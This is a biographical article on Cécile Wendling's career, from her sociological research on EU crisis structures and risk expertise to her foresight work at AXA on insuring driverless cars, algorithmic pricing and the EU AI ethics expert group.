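# Cécile Wendling: a career from the sociology of crises to public foresight and security strategy at AXA

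## Studies, doctorate and research on how institutions handle risk

Cécile Wendling is a French social scientist who has spent much of her career helping large organisations prepare for the future. She worked for the French defence ministry's strategic research institute, the Paris think tank Futuribles and the insurer AXA, where she was group head of foresight and later group head of security strategy. Her biography on the School of International Futures (SOIF) website describes her as "a futurist and a strategist" and gives her academic focus as the sociology of risks and crises.

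Wendling's career spans strategic foresight and the sociology of organisations. Her early academic research belongs mostly to the second field and examines public bodies whose job is to deal with danger. Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions. Whereas a forecaster at an insurer might estimate how many houses will flood next year, a colleague doing foresight would describe a few quite different situations the company could face in fifteen years and ask what it should start doing now in view of all of them. The sociology of organisations is the study of how organisations form, copy one another, cooperate and make decisions. A sociologist in this field studying a failed rescue would ask who could give orders to whom, which procedures people followed, and where those procedures had come from.

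The fullest account of Wendling's training is the author's note in her *L'approche globale dans la gestion civilo-militaire des crises* (2010), a study she wrote at the defence ministry's institute. She holds a master's degree from the business school ESCP Europe, on a track through Paris, Oxford and Berlin, and a research master's from Sciences Po in Paris in comparative societies and politics, specialising in Europe. Her doctorate, in political and social sciences, is from the European University Institute in Florence. She worked as a consultant for McKinsey in Berlin, and in Paris for KPMG's public-sector practice and for CM International. Before joining the defence institute, she was a visiting researcher at the Centre de sociologie des organisations (CSO), a research centre of Sciences Po and the CNRS, the French national research organisation. It is unclear from the note, which has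 no dates, whether she worked as a consultant before, during or after her doctorate.

A second source for the doctorate is the European University Institute's *2011 Publications Directory*, which lists her thesis as *The European Union Response to Emergencies: A Sociological Neo-Institutionalist Approach* and dates it 2009. Since the directory covers October 2009 to December 2010, she probably completed it in the last months of 2009. The entry doesn't name a supervisor, and no other public record naming one has been found.

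### Why the European Union had two crisis structures

"Neo-institutionalist" in the thesis title refers to a family of theories about why institutions take the shape they do. The sociological branch holds that people who set up a new body rarely design the best tool from scratch, and instead use forms that they already know and that others will accept as proper. This was a minority approach in research on the European Union. In *Sociology, institutionalism and the European Union*, Jenson and Mérand complained that a narrow institutionalism dominated the field, with too much attention to formal organisations and too little to informal practices, symbols and power. Wendling's work goes some way towards what they wanted, since she studies formal structures but asks who brought a given model into the Union and where they had found it.

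Her test case was the duplication between the two separate emergency structures that the European Union had by the end of 2005. The older one was the Community Civil Protection Mechanism, through which member states cooperated in disasters. Farmer (2012), in *Civil Protection from Disasters*, gives its legal basis as Decision 2001/792/EC, Euratom, published in the Official Journal on 15 November 2001. The European Commission's environment department managed it.

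The newer structure was the Emergency and Crisis Coordination Arrangements. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, created them on 29 November 2005, and justice and home affairs ministers formally approved them a few days later, according to *European Union Integrated Political Crisis Response Arrangements*, an article on the Union's crisis law. Wendling's summary places them under the "European Council", which is strictly the name for the meetings of heads of state and government. This possible slip doesn't affect her argument, because in either case national governments ran the newer structure and the Commission ran the other.

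In *Explaining the Emergence of Different European Union Crisis and Emergency Management Structures* (2010), a nine-page article in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*, Wendling examines why the European Union had two such structures. Both were meant to improve cooperation between member states, and both dealt with natural, industrial and man-made emergencies inside and outside the Union's borders. The article appeared within a year of her thesis and shares its subject and theoretical approach.

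She used the concept of "divergent isomorphism". Sociologists use "isomorphism" to mean the way organisations in the same line of work come to resemble each other. In the classic 1983 account, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways this happens: a law or a powerful partner imposes a form, people unsure what to do imitate a body that looks successful, or professionals with the same training bring the same habits to every employer. In their account, copying makes organisations more alike. In the case Wendling studied, it left the Union with two unlike bodies, because the founders of each European structure copied a different older model.

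To show this, she used process tracing on two case studies, one for each structure. Researchers using this method reconstruct a sequence of events and decisions, usually from documents and interviews, and check at each step whether the evidence fits the proposed cause better than its rivals. The method suits a claim about copying, since two organisations can look alike either because one served as the model for the other or because both arrived at the same solution to the same problem. Evidence that particular people knew the older model and applied it to the new organisation can distinguish between these explanations, which a comparison of organisation charts cannot do.

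She found that the Community Civil Protection Mechanism copied the Community's existing framework for marine pollution, under which member states cooperated on spills at sea, while the Crisis Coordination Arrangements copied NATO. These choices make sense given who was in charge. A Commission department responsible for the environment ran the Mechanism and could easily draw on an environmental scheme. The Arrangements were for national governments coordinating among themselves on matters that included terrorism, and most of those governments belonged to NATO.

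A more mundane explanation is that the Union built two structures because it had two jobs, sending practical help and getting governments to agree quickly at a political level. *European Union Integrated Political Crisis Response Arrangements* lends this some support, since the definition of a crisis it quotes from EU law centres on the need for "timely policy coordination and response at Union political level". Both explanations can be true. A division of labour might explain why the Union wanted a second structure, but copying would still be needed to explain why it looked like NATO rather than a larger version of the first. Two cases are enough to show that this kind of imitation can happen, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in the Union.

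Two years later, *The development of European Union emergency and crisis management structures* (Wendling, 2012), a chapter in a Routledge book on European homeland security, returned to the same two structures. It adds context that the article, with its close focus on models, left out. The chapter places both structures in a decade of emergencies, from the attacks of 11 September 2001 to the London bombings of 2005, when governments were reviewing how responders had performed and asking more of the Union. Wendling then looks for the elements of "constraint, opportunity and repositioning" behind each structure, terms that leave more room for organisations using a crisis to claim a new role. She dates the pressure to adapt to the end of the 1990s, although the first structure's legal text came out about two months after the September attacks.

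### Social scientists in risk agencies

While attached to the CSO, Wendling also studied the public agencies that judge whether pesticides, food additives and new materials are safe. In her earlier research on European structures, she had examined where institutions get their form. She now examined whose knowledge the agencies take into account, a question that directly concerned her own profession.

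*What role for social scientists in risk expertise?* (Wendling, 2012) first sorts the participants in decisions about health and environmental risks. Three groups are easy to identify. Natural and technical scientists, above all toxicologists, epidemiologists and microbiologists, assess the risk. Policy makers decide what to do about it. The lay public has a growing part through consultations and other participatory schemes. Risk agencies, which sociologists call "boundary organisations" because they sit between science and politics, bring these groups together. Some accounts add economists, who weigh costs against benefits; ethicists, who set out the moral choices; and lawyers, who can justify a ban or an authorisation. Sociologists and other social scientists have no recognised place, although they have produced a great deal of research on risk.

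She looked for the reason in a critical review of the literature and concluded that it was partly a mismatch of expectations. When an agency calls in social scientists, they often want to do something different from what the natural scientists and officials want from them. This mismatch is a more interesting explanation than simple prejudice because it would lead to disappointment even if both sides meant well. But social scientists wrote most of the literature on this subject, so a review of it mostly reflects their views.

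Research on nuclear waste soon drew on the paper. *Analyse du rôle des chercheurs en sciences sociales* (Lits, 2013) set out to extend her finding of contradictory expectations through a history of the nuclear debate since 1945 and fieldwork in Belgium between 2009 and 2012. Lits traced the dispute back to the beginnings of nuclear technology. In 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago wrote a report on the political and social consequences of the bomb and felt obliged to propose remedies themselves. The following year, the sociologist Talcott Parsons objected that training in natural science does not make anyone competent in social problems. Engineers continued to take on such problems, and in 1969 Chauncey Starr proposed to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" by weighing the accidental deaths a technology causes against its benefits in a calculation.

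Social scientists later criticised this approach in two ways, and the difference between them largely explains Wendling's mismatch. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic accepted that experts can measure risk objectively, and studied why the public sees it differently. An agency can easily employ such researchers, usually to improve communication or run consultations. Sociologists and anthropologists of science, among them Mary Douglas, Brian Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, argued that the experts' own assessments already contain social and political choices. Researchers of this school will want to study the agency's toxicologists or engineers as well as the worried neighbours. Lits quotes a 2012 job advertisement from ONDRAF, the Belgian nuclear waste agency, for social scientists to develop methods for participatory decision-making. Sociologists of the second school might apply for such a job even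 though it suits the first school better.

Wendling followed the review with a comparison of practice in six countries, four in Europe and two in North America. It opened a 2014 special issue of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. *The Use of Social Sciences in Risk Assessment and Risk Management Organisations* (Borraz and Vergriette, 2014), the issue's editorial, summarises it. The background was a 2011 survey of fifteen public organisations that assess or manage environmental and health risks, and a workshop in Paris in January 2013 where researchers and practitioners from seven countries discussed the results. The workshop was organised by the CSO, where Borraz worked, and ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational health, where Vergriette worked. Their summary therefore comes from the hosts and is sympathetic to the use of social sciences in such organisations.

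The agencies had tried many ways of working with social scientists, and officials generally agreed that the social sciences matter for understanding risk. Yet the results were "strikingly similar", with little of this knowledge reaching expert assessments or decisions. Such similar results under such varied arrangements suggest a cause beyond one badly run agency or one country's habits.

Wendling offered several explanations. Social science takes time and money. It also complicates a procedure meant to simplify an already complicated problem. And it blurs the border between science and politics, which agencies work hard to keep clear. Borraz and Vergriette add that most of the people involved do not believe this border exists in practice, but defend it anyway because it protects them from unwanted influence and criticism.

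Other papers in the issue illustrate these explanations. Yannick Barthe joined a group of French experts who were preparing a report on the risks of electromagnetic fields and wanted a synthesis of the social science on the subject. He soon began studying the expert procedure itself, and concluded that the experts' values shaped their evaluation of the risk without anyone openly discussing them. The difference between what the experts wanted and what Barthe studied is an example of the mismatch of expectations Wendling describes. The affair ended badly for another reason. The head of the agency issued recommendations that several leading experts thought inconsistent with their findings, and they publicly denounced a political reading of their advice. The paper by Keune and colleagues, on a programme in Flanders that measured pollutants in people's bodies, supports the point about how much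 effort such work takes. Social scientists there designed a procedure for experts and stakeholders to weigh the evidence together. It worked, but Keune and colleagues doubted that others could easily repeat it, because it was so demanding.

From inside an agency, some of Wendling's explanations for the limited use of social scientists look more like good reasons for it. A director with a deadline and a fixed budget might well decide that a slower and more complicated assessment is a worse one. The editors reply that agencies recover the time later, because opponents can't so easily attack the finished report as incomplete or biased. They concede that nobody had yet demonstrated this, and call it the greatest challenge for the field. Wendling's proposals for improvement all depend on agency heads and policy makers, who had so far made little use of social scientists, being willing and able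 to bring them in.

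## Defence research and foresight for public bodies

According to Wendling (2017), she went to work at the French defence ministry after her thesis. Officials there were drafting the White Paper on defence and security, a statement of national strategy that criticised a lack of anticipation and strategic thinking about future risks. The ministry's strategic research institute, the Institut de recherche stratégique de l'École militaire (IRSEM), then recruited her. She gave this account in a talk on 17 May 2017 at the École de Paris du management, an association that organises debates on management. The published account of the talk is titled *Assurance et nouvelles technologies*.

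She can't have finished her thesis before working at the ministry during the drafting of the White Paper, because the White Paper came out in June 2008 and her thesis dates from 2009. The next White Paper appeared in 2013, which is too late. Perhaps she took the post while still completing her doctorate, or was thinking of the months when the ministry was acting on the White Paper's criticism. The author's note in her 2010 study doesn't mention the ministry post. Her time at IRSEM is much better documented. She can't have joined before 1 January 2010, when four of the ministry's research centres merged to form the institute, and by November of that year it had published a book-length study by her.

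### A doctrine without a definition

That study is about the comprehensive approach, the doctrine that civilian and military actors should coordinate security, governance and development work in a crisis. After a war, for instance, soldiers may be able to hold a town but can't run its courts or restart its farms, and the people who can may need soldiers to get there.

By 2010 most large organisations that dealt with crises had taken up the comprehensive approach, but they meant different things by it. In *The Comprehensive Approach to Civil-Military Crisis Management*, the English edition of the study, Wendling lists "integrated approach", "whole of government", "networked security" and "3D" (diplomacy, development, defence) among the rival names. Organisations also disagreed about which crises the term covered. Some officials in France wanted to keep it for failed states, while the UN also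 used it for major disasters and the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe also used it for terrorism. Some bodies practised the approach without naming it.

Organisations also wanted better coordination for different reasons. Drawing on the researchers Cedric de Coning and Karsten Friis, Wendling mentions tight budgets, fear of failed states, citizens' reluctance to accept military casualties for long and, in NATO's case, a search for legitimacy. Organisations that lack money can therefore expect quite different things from coordination than those that lack legitimacy, even when both agree to it.

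People disagreed about where the term "comprehensive approach" came from. Some credited UN documents of the late 1990s and Kofi Annan, then the UN's secretary-general. Others pointed to Danish influence in NATO and the alliance's 2008 Bucharest summit. Some soldiers and aid workers thought it was a fashionable label for links that had always existed. Wendling, however, distinguishes the approach from the older military practice of civil-military cooperation, which aims to keep the local population neutral while the army operates. The newer doctrine aims to win the population over by rebuilding and restoring government, and planning for it starts in capitals and headquarters before a crisis breaks out.

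Her interviewees often named Kosovo as the turning point. In 1999, NATO bombed the territory and also managed refugee camps, which aid agencies regarded as their job. Because NATO and the agencies were now working in the same area, it was hard to avoid the question of how to coordinate them. After the attacks of September 2001, American money went into aid work as a means of fighting terrorism, which brought military and humanitarian work closer still.

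In Wendling's account, the doctrine moved back and forth between improvisation in the field and official texts at headquarters, and from one organisation to the next. Her research on the European Union's crisis structures had already dealt with institutions that borrow from each other. Here she adds self-interest as a motive. Scholars of the Copenhagen School use the term "securitisation" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a security matter. Wendling observes that if a government treats poverty or the absence of courts as a security threat, the problem gets more public attention and money, and the organisation dealing with it can justify its existence. This may also help to explain why the definition stayed vague, since a loose term lets every organisation claim new tasks.

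The study examines how the doctrine was applied in three operations: the EU's naval mission Atalanta off Somalia, NATO's campaign in Afghanistan and the UN mission in Liberia. It then compares the United States, Germany, Britain and France. The four differed in their approach to provincial reconstruction teams, joint units of soldiers and civilians that did rebuilding work in Afghanistan. The Americans invented these teams. Germany's concentrated on development, Britain's followed its counterinsurgency tradition, and France had no model of its own. The four also differed at home. Britain relied on a dedicated Stabilisation Unit, whereas the American concept was mainly about coordinating the parts of the American government. Since four allies in the same war organised the same kind of work so differently, a shared definition at NATO headquarters would probably not have changed much on the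 ground.

The hardest dilemma Wendling identifies is between humanitarian neutrality and the armed engagement of states. Aid workers can often reach people on both sides of a war because neither side regards them as an enemy. Once they share a plan with one of the armies, the other side may stop seeing them as neutral. She devotes a chapter to the critical position of non-governmental organisations and asks whether the doctrine has made their work more dangerous. In her analysis, some of them are more exposed than others, and working alongside soldiers is easier after a natural disaster. Another dilemma is that international organisations advertise their cooperation while quietly competing.

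Wendling expected the comprehensive approach to strengthen the EU and the UN, because only they could manage both the civilian and the military side of a crisis, and to leave NATO and the African Union in search of legitimacy. (The English edition's synopsis mistakenly lists NATO instead of the UN among the organisations strengthened, and has "cooperation" where the French has "competition".) Her reasoning assumes that coordination favours the organisations with the widest range of capabilities. It could also favour a specialist, since the others could hardly do without an alliance that is much better at fighting than anyone else. Wendling was interested in that possibility too, and in October 2010 she gave a paper in New York on whether the approach could bring the UN and NATO closer together.

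### Fukushima and the move to Futuribles

After the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, Wendling worked with Olivier Borraz of the CSO on a study meant, as she put it in 2017, to understand and anticipate the possibility of a similar accident in France. She did not give its title, sponsor or findings. Since both were sociologists of organisations, they probably looked at operators, regulators and emergency services more than at reactor design.

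Wendling says the study drew her further and further into foresight on risk and security. Hugues de Jouvenel, who headed Futuribles, then invited her to join the organisation, where she carried out assignments for ministries and large companies. By 2013 she was its director of research.

### Social media in a crisis

One of these assignments was for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares public policies and advises on them. On 29 June 2012, it held a workshop in Geneva with the International Risk Governance Council, where people from twelve OECD countries discussed what social media meant for emergency services. *The Use of Social Media in Risk and Crisis Communication* (Wendling, Radisch and Jacobzone, 2013) built on that discussion and a review of the literature. Wendling prepared the text under the supervision of Radisch and Jacobzone, who worked at the OECD.

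The paper describes three steps from passive to dynamic use, each with a checklist of yes-or-no questions that an emergency service can ask itself.

In the first step, listening, a service watches what people post for "digital smoke signals", sudden changes that may be early signs of trouble. The ten questions cover, for example, whether it monitors social media regularly, trains staff to do so and includes social media in its exercises. The best example comes from FEMA, the American federal emergency agency. During a series of tornadoes in 2011, its staff noticed that people on Twitter were reporting damage in an unusual number of places. Craig Fugate, the agency's head, wanted to send supplies to all of them immediately. His team objected that there was no accurate damage estimate yet. Fugate replied that waiting for a formal assessment would delay the supplies by 12 to 24 hours, and that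 sending the trucks would be worth it even if half the supplies came back unused.

After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, by contrast, staff at Ushahidi, a platform for mapping reports from the public, found that text messages correlated with damage to buildings. A blogger from the University of London doubted that this was useful. The correlation became weakly negative after controlling for the presence of buildings, damaged or not, so the messages may mostly have shown where the built-up areas were. Fugate's method can tolerate this sort of error because a truck sent to the wrong town can be redirected. A commander deciding which of two collapsed districts should get the only rescue team would need much better data.

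In the second step, the service talks to the public. Social media can carry a warning quickly to everyone or to people in one small area, which helps to keep escape routes clear. The checklist for this step is the longest, with 22 questions. Some are basic, such as whether the organisation has a Facebook page. Others are about preparation, such as whether it has built hidden pages that it can launch when a crisis begins and whether it can approve messages quickly. The Japanese authorities opened a Twitter page in Japanese on 13 March 2011, two days after the earthquake and tsunami, then one in English on 16 March and a Facebook page a week later. People soon used the pages to attack Japan over whaling and nuclear power. Emergency responders in Japan also put up printed notices, which could reach people who didn't use social media.

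The third step is conversation, in which the service answers questions, invites corrections and, at the most advanced level, lets survivors report that they are safe or ask for help. The twelve questions for this step are the most demanding, because someone who posts a call for help may reasonably expect a rescue. Experts quoted in the paper worried that services could be legally liable for requests they failed to answer. The work also requires staff. The Los Angeles Fire Department committed three officers to its accounts over each 24-hour period, which Wendling and colleagues admit not every service can do. They advise each service to decide how far to go and to tell the public plainly what it can't do.

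Wendling's earlier research on expertise shows most clearly in the paper's argument that disaster victims and members of campaign groups can build up real expertise and share it by phone without waiting for officials. The paper accordingly expresses caution about heavy regulation. It discusses a law in the Mexican state of Veracruz against spreading false rumours that may trigger panic, and warns that governments could use such laws for censorship.

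The checklists are easy to use, but they count activities, and Wendling and her colleagues concede that there was little evidence on what those activities achieved. For example, the number of people who follow a page doesn't show whether any of them left a flooded house sooner. Some questions, such as whether the organisation outsources its social media communication, have no clearly better answer. This makes the framework less useful for comparing countries, one of its stated purposes, because two governments could get the same score even if one was far better at warning people.

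A 2019 biography of Wendling, for the French conference Les Rencontres économiques, lists an OECD report on "big data" in risk and crisis management. This is probably the social media paper under another name. The biography doesn't list that paper separately, the two titles are almost identical apart from the technology, and the paper discusses how to extract patterns from large flows of data. There may have been a second report, but the biography alone is weak evidence for it.

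### Faster foresight for the European Commission

The same biography calls Wendling rapporteur of the EU's expert group on foresight modelling, a role that normally involves writing up the group's discussions and drafting its report. The Swedish university Chalmers credits that report, the European Commission's *Concurrent Design Foresight* (2015), to eight people, Köhler, Addarii and colleagues, and Wendling is not among them. She may still have been rapporteur, since a list of authors may leave out the person who took the notes, but the only evidence for it is her own biography.

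The report came out after she had moved to AXA. It cites a document from October 2014, and by her own account she joined AXA around the spring of that year. She may have started there while still at Futuribles.

"Concurrent design" is an engineering term. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2018) describes it as developing a complex system with many disciplines and inputs at the same time, in the hope of a faster and more inventive process. In one ESA project on the design of parts, engineers were to consider all possible materials and manufacturing technologies from the start, along with how each part fits the rest of the system. When specialists work one after another instead, they may discover late that the chosen shape is impossible to make.

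The expert group argued that foresight on fast-changing problems needs quicker and more experimental methods, including modelling and simulation. A conventional exercise might spend a year on scenarios and deliver them after ministers had already decided. The group also wanted foresight tied to each phase of decision-making and organised as a network across policy areas, so that the Commission could respond rapidly to new questions.

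The group also wanted wider participation from experts, interested parties and the public, both to draw on more knowledge and to make the results more legitimate. Participation takes time, so a foresight unit under pressure to answer quickly would be tempted to leave the public out, much as risk agencies had left out social scientists. Running the work in parallel saves some time, but it can't make people available sooner or shorten the debates they need to have.

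### AXA 2030

Wendling moved into the private sector through another assignment for Futuribles, in which she assisted AXA for two years with a programme called AXA 2030. At the end of it, AXA hired her as its group head of foresight. If she joined in 2014, the assignment probably began around 2012, so she would have been advising AXA while she prepared the OECD paper. She wrote that paper for the OECD's High Level Risk Forum, and AXA was one of the forum's private funders. In her 2017 talk, she did not describe what the AXA 2030 programme produced.

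## Head of foresight at AXA and adviser to the EU on artificial intelligence

Wendling joined AXA in about 2014 and first worked in its Data Innovation Lab. In her 2017 talk, she described the lab as a unit for artificial intelligence, while Swiss Re's *Philippe Marie-Jeanne*, a biography of its founder, mentions big data. After a year, AXA moved her to the strategy department because it had become clear that data would affect the whole company.

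Intelligent Insurer's *AXA's Cécile Wendling predicts the transformation of re/insurance* (2016) lists her as "head of R&D foresight". A Newton Media conference biography, apparently from 2017, lists her as group head of foresight in corporate responsibility and public affairs, so the post seems to have moved again. By then her topics included a good deal of ethics and law. She held the foresight post for about six years before moving to security strategy. Olivier Desbiey has been AXA's head of foresight since 2020, according to EuroSIMA's *Olivier Desbiey*.

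### The Foresight Squad

When Wendling began working on driverless cars in 2014, many of her colleagues thought they were science fiction and expected nothing significant for another twenty years. She came to see this reaction as normal, because people who do foresight raise frightening subjects that are not yet in the news and have no figures on future profits to offer. She called foresight a combat sport, a phrase Pierre Bourdieu had used about sociology.

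Her response was the Foresight Squad, a team of five named after the special forces that go first into difficult terrain. The other four came from places such as the AXA Research Fund, which finances academic research, and the emerging risks department. The squad belonged to no department and chose its own topics, spending four to nine months on each.

For its first topic, insuring driverless cars, the squad carried out about a hundred interviews and wrote a report. Each project ended with a workshop where the squad and other colleagues had to agree on three concepts for AXA to test in pilots. Wendling admitted that these colleagues were usually not very happy to be there. In May 2017 the squad had just delivered a report on smart cities, with trials to follow in the United Kingdom, Mexico City and Singapore, and was about to start on the future of work. For the pilots it relied on other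 parts of the group, including an incubator, a venture fund and two labs in Silicon Valley and China that looked for promising start-ups.

Wendling cited one business result. Some time after the report on driverless cars, a large carmaker approached AXA's motor insurance department about the subject, and the department asked the squad to help set up a partnership. The squad hadn't found this customer, but it had answers ready when the carmaker came. This is Wendling's own account, and she gave neither the carmaker's name nor the terms. AXA (2018) announced a three-year partnership with Navya, a maker of autonomous vehicles, in October 2018, but nothing connects it to her team.

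She had expected the next studies to be easier, but each time she had to start fighting again, with a new subject and new people who had other priorities. This looks like a result of the squad's independence. A team outside the departments can study something no manager has asked for, but it then has to persuade a manager to act on it. The workshop and the pilots make sense as a response, since a manager who has helped to pick a concept is less likely to ignore it. But the problem returned, because once a pilot had made a subject credible, a dedicated team took it over and the squad had to start again with another.

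Experiments also helped AXA with regulators. Wendling arranged a meeting between the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers, and the director of AXA's lab in Shanghai, who described how large China's digital insurers had become. She called this discussion decisive in allowing AXA to start trials in France, with regular meetings to decide whether a new product protected customers well enough and whether it might make the insurer unstable.

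### Insuring machines that make mistakes

Discussing how to insure AI, Wendling said that all great innovations had led to new kinds of insurance and could not have developed without them. She gave the example of sailors, who explored the world because someone would insure their ships. She thought driverless cars would also need new kinds of insurance, but saw several obstacles.

The first is the lack of data. Insurers estimate what a risk will cost from records of past losses, and in 2017 there were hardly any for driverless cars. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars run for a year without causing a serious injury. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about three serious injuries per 1,000 cars a year. If each injury costs €1 million, the insurer needs between almost nothing and €3,000 per car a year to cover them, a range too wide to set a price. AXA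 tried to learn from aviation, where insurers had already dealt with automated landings.

Ownership was also a difficulty, because motor insurance is designed for people who buy a car and insure it. In most scenarios people would use driverless cars without owning them, so insurers would cover fleets. Wendling called this very different but didn't explain why. One reason is probably that cars with the same software can all fail in the same way on the same day, whereas insurance relies on only a few customers having accidents in any one year.

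It is also unclear who should pay when a driverless car causes an accident. The car depends on other vehicles and on the road around it, so the fault could lie with the carmaker, the software developer or the city that installed the sensors. AXA's chief executive, Thomas Buberl, had a simpler answer. AXA's *#FastForward to the future* (2018) quotes him as saying that the driver's personal contract would become "a manufacturer's product liability, maybe focused on cyber risks". That would settle whom the victim can claim from first, but the carmaker and the city may still argue for years about who ultimately pays.

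AI also makes it harder to separate property, health and life insurance. In one of Wendling's examples, a building worker uses robotic arms to lift loads, takes them home one evening to help a friend move house, and gets hurt when they malfunction. It is hard to say whether this is a private or a work accident, and whether property or health insurance should pay. In her other, more speculative example, people may drink more if self-driving cars can take them home, and life insurers might eventually notice the effect in their mortality tables.

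EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which answers part of the liability question. It covers software and AI and makes it easier for victims to prove their case, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Manufacturers, including software developers, are liable regardless of fault. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The EU has withdrawn a separate proposal on AI liability, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are split over bringing such rules back. Insurers also disagree about whether to cover AI. Some large ones have reportedly asked American state regulators to let them exclude it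 from corporate policies, according to Insurance Times, while AXA's chief underwriting officer, Nancy Bewlay, argues against exclusion and AXA XL, a division of the group, covers some generative AI risks. Businesses adopted generative AI without waiting for insurers to settle this, which suggests that Wendling's historical claim was too strong.

### Prices nobody can explain

Wendling was at least as worried about insurers' own use of AI. Her main example was AXA Drive, a phone app that scored how people accelerated, braked and took corners. As far as she knew, no insurer yet used such a tool to penalise customers, though some rewarded good drivers with cinema tickets or pizza. AXA did not yet have enough experience with the app to say whether people with better scores had fewer accidents.

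Machine learning models that use this kind of data to set prices adjust their list of variables as they learn. This makes them increasingly hard to supervise, yet an insurer is supposed to be able to explain its prices. Wendling mentioned studies in which customers more or less accepted that an insurance agent might charge them more because of a bad mood. They were much less willing to accept a robot charging them €38.27 a month when their neighbour paid €25.12. The AXA Research Fund financed a university chair on how people receive decisions delivered through machines.

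But a clear explanation doesn't make a price fair. Wendling described a Dutch gas supplier that demanded a deposit from customers with poor bank credit scores. Anybody can understand that rule, but she asked whether this was the kind of society people wanted.

An insurer can also discriminate by accident. It might leave gender out of its model but include the colour of the car or what the customer buys in shops. If men and women differ in these things and also in their claims, the insurer can end up charging by gender. In Europe this is a legal problem as well as a moral one, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 against different premiums for men and women.

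One safeguard was the EU's data protection regulation, due to apply from May 2018. Under it, customers could, for instance, let an insurer use their age for prevention but not to calculate the premium. Wendling warned that existing computer systems had not been built for such individual choices, and that fines could reach 5% of worldwide turnover (the actual ceiling is 4%). Data privacy remained one of her main subjects, and she spoke at a Danish event about ethical algorithms for insuring smart cars and connected devices, according to dit.dk's *Cecile Wendling*.

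### The insurer that behaves well alone

Wendling said AXA firmly believed that an insurer should pool risks rather than divide up its customers to get rid of the least attractive ones. But she argued that if an insurer gave up an unethical variable while its competitors kept using it, it would collect the "bad" customers nobody else wanted and might eventually go out of business. The same would happen, she said, if it alone refused to sort people into groups of fewer than ten.

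An insurer that charges everyone the same price tends to attract and keep the customers who cost it more, which economists call adverse selection. In an invented example that leaves out running costs and profit, an insurer has 100 customers. Eighty are careful and cost €200 a year each in claims, and twenty are risky and cost €700 each. The insurer charges everyone the average, €300. Then its rivals start using a variable, such as shopping habits, to tell the two groups apart, and offer careful people cover for €200.

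| What happens | Careful customers | Risky customers | Premiums | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the variable; price €300 | 80 | 20 | €30,000 | €30,000 | €0 |
| Rivals use it; half the careful customers leave | 40 | 20 | €18,000 | €22,000 | −€4,000 |
| The insurer raises its price to €367; the other careful customers leave | 0 | 20 | €7,340 | €14,000 | −€6,660 |
| The insurer raises its price to €700 | 0 | 20 | €14,000 | €14,000 | €0 |

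In the last row the insurer breaks even again, but its risky customers pay what the rivals would have charged them. By keeping to its principles, it has lost eighty customers without helping anyone. In practice it would do worse before reaching that point, because the low price would also attract risky drivers from other companies.

The argument depends on the variable. Giving up a variable costs an insurer almost nothing if it hardly predicts claims or if the insurer's other data contain the same information. The insurer also loses customers only if they notice a better offer and bother to switch. An insurer acting alone can therefore do more on ethics than Wendling's warning suggests, except where the variable is really valuable.

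Her remedy was to turn good practice into shared professional standards, or even impose it on everyone. This works in the example because if no insurer may use the variable, careful customers have no cheaper offer and the price stays at €300. Each careful customer pays €100 more than they cost, and the €8,000 this raises gives each risky customer a €400 discount. Whether that is fair depends on the variable, and most people would accept it more readily for an inherited illness than for speeding.

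A voluntary standard would probably not last. Any insurer that secretly broke it could charge careful customers €250, win them from its competitors and earn €50 on each. The second half of her proposal, imposing the standard, is therefore much more important than the first. Even then, an insurer could obey a ban on one variable and get the same result from three others, so a regulator would have to look at the prices people pay. To check for discrimination by gender, the regulator would need to know customers' gender, which is awkward because the rule is meant to keep that information out.

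Customers can also leave the pool. In the same talk Wendling described Teambrella, an app that let groups such as ten careful drivers insure each other from a common pot. Such groups select good risks without any algorithm, and a standard for insurance companies might not apply to them. She also expected lightly regulated Chinese insurers to come to Europe sooner or later. The argument may be right even though AXA had an obvious commercial interest in rules that would bind these competitors too.

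### The European expert group

In 2018 Wendling got the chance to work on common rules as a member of the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The Commission named the group's 52 experts on 14 June, choosing them from nearly 500 applications, according to *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) confirms the membership stated in her biographies, listing "Cecile Wendling, AXA" among the group's members. Of the 50 experts in the group's final composition, 23 came from industry and 17 from universities, according to Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*. He defended industry's large share on the grounds that the Commission needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors.

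The group first wrote ethics guidelines. The December 2018 draft had ten requirements for trustworthy AI, and the final version of April 2019 had seven: human control and oversight, reliability and safety, privacy and well-managed data, openness about how a system reaches its results, fair treatment of people, avoidance of harm to society or the environment, and accountability for what the system does. The group also wrote policy and investment recommendations for the Commission, published in June 2019.

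On 17 July 2020 the EU's high-level expert group on AI presented an assessment list, with questions for developers and users of AI to ask themselves about each of the seven requirements. More than 350 organisations and individuals took part in the trial of an earlier version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Companies could add or ignore questions, and the list came with no certification scheme, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*. The list does little to solve the problem of the lone ethical insurer, because a company that answers every question honestly can still lose its careful customers to a competitor that never used it.

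No available source shows what Wendling contributed. The draft guidelines proposed four use cases for more detailed work, and two of them, autonomous driving and insurance premiums, were subjects she had worked on for years. The group chose the cases from suggestions by all its members and by a wider public forum, so the overlap does not show that she proposed them. In her one public comment from these months, in AXA Research Fund's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she complained that the debate had split between people who expected AI to solve all of society's problems and people with an "apocalyptic" vision of it.

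She was also on the board of Impact AI, according to her 2019 biography for Les Rencontres économiques. AXA described Impact AI as a think tank launched by Microsoft and was already taking part in it by April 2018. According to her SOIF biography, the French insurance magazine *L'Argus de l'assurance* named her digital woman of the year in 2018.

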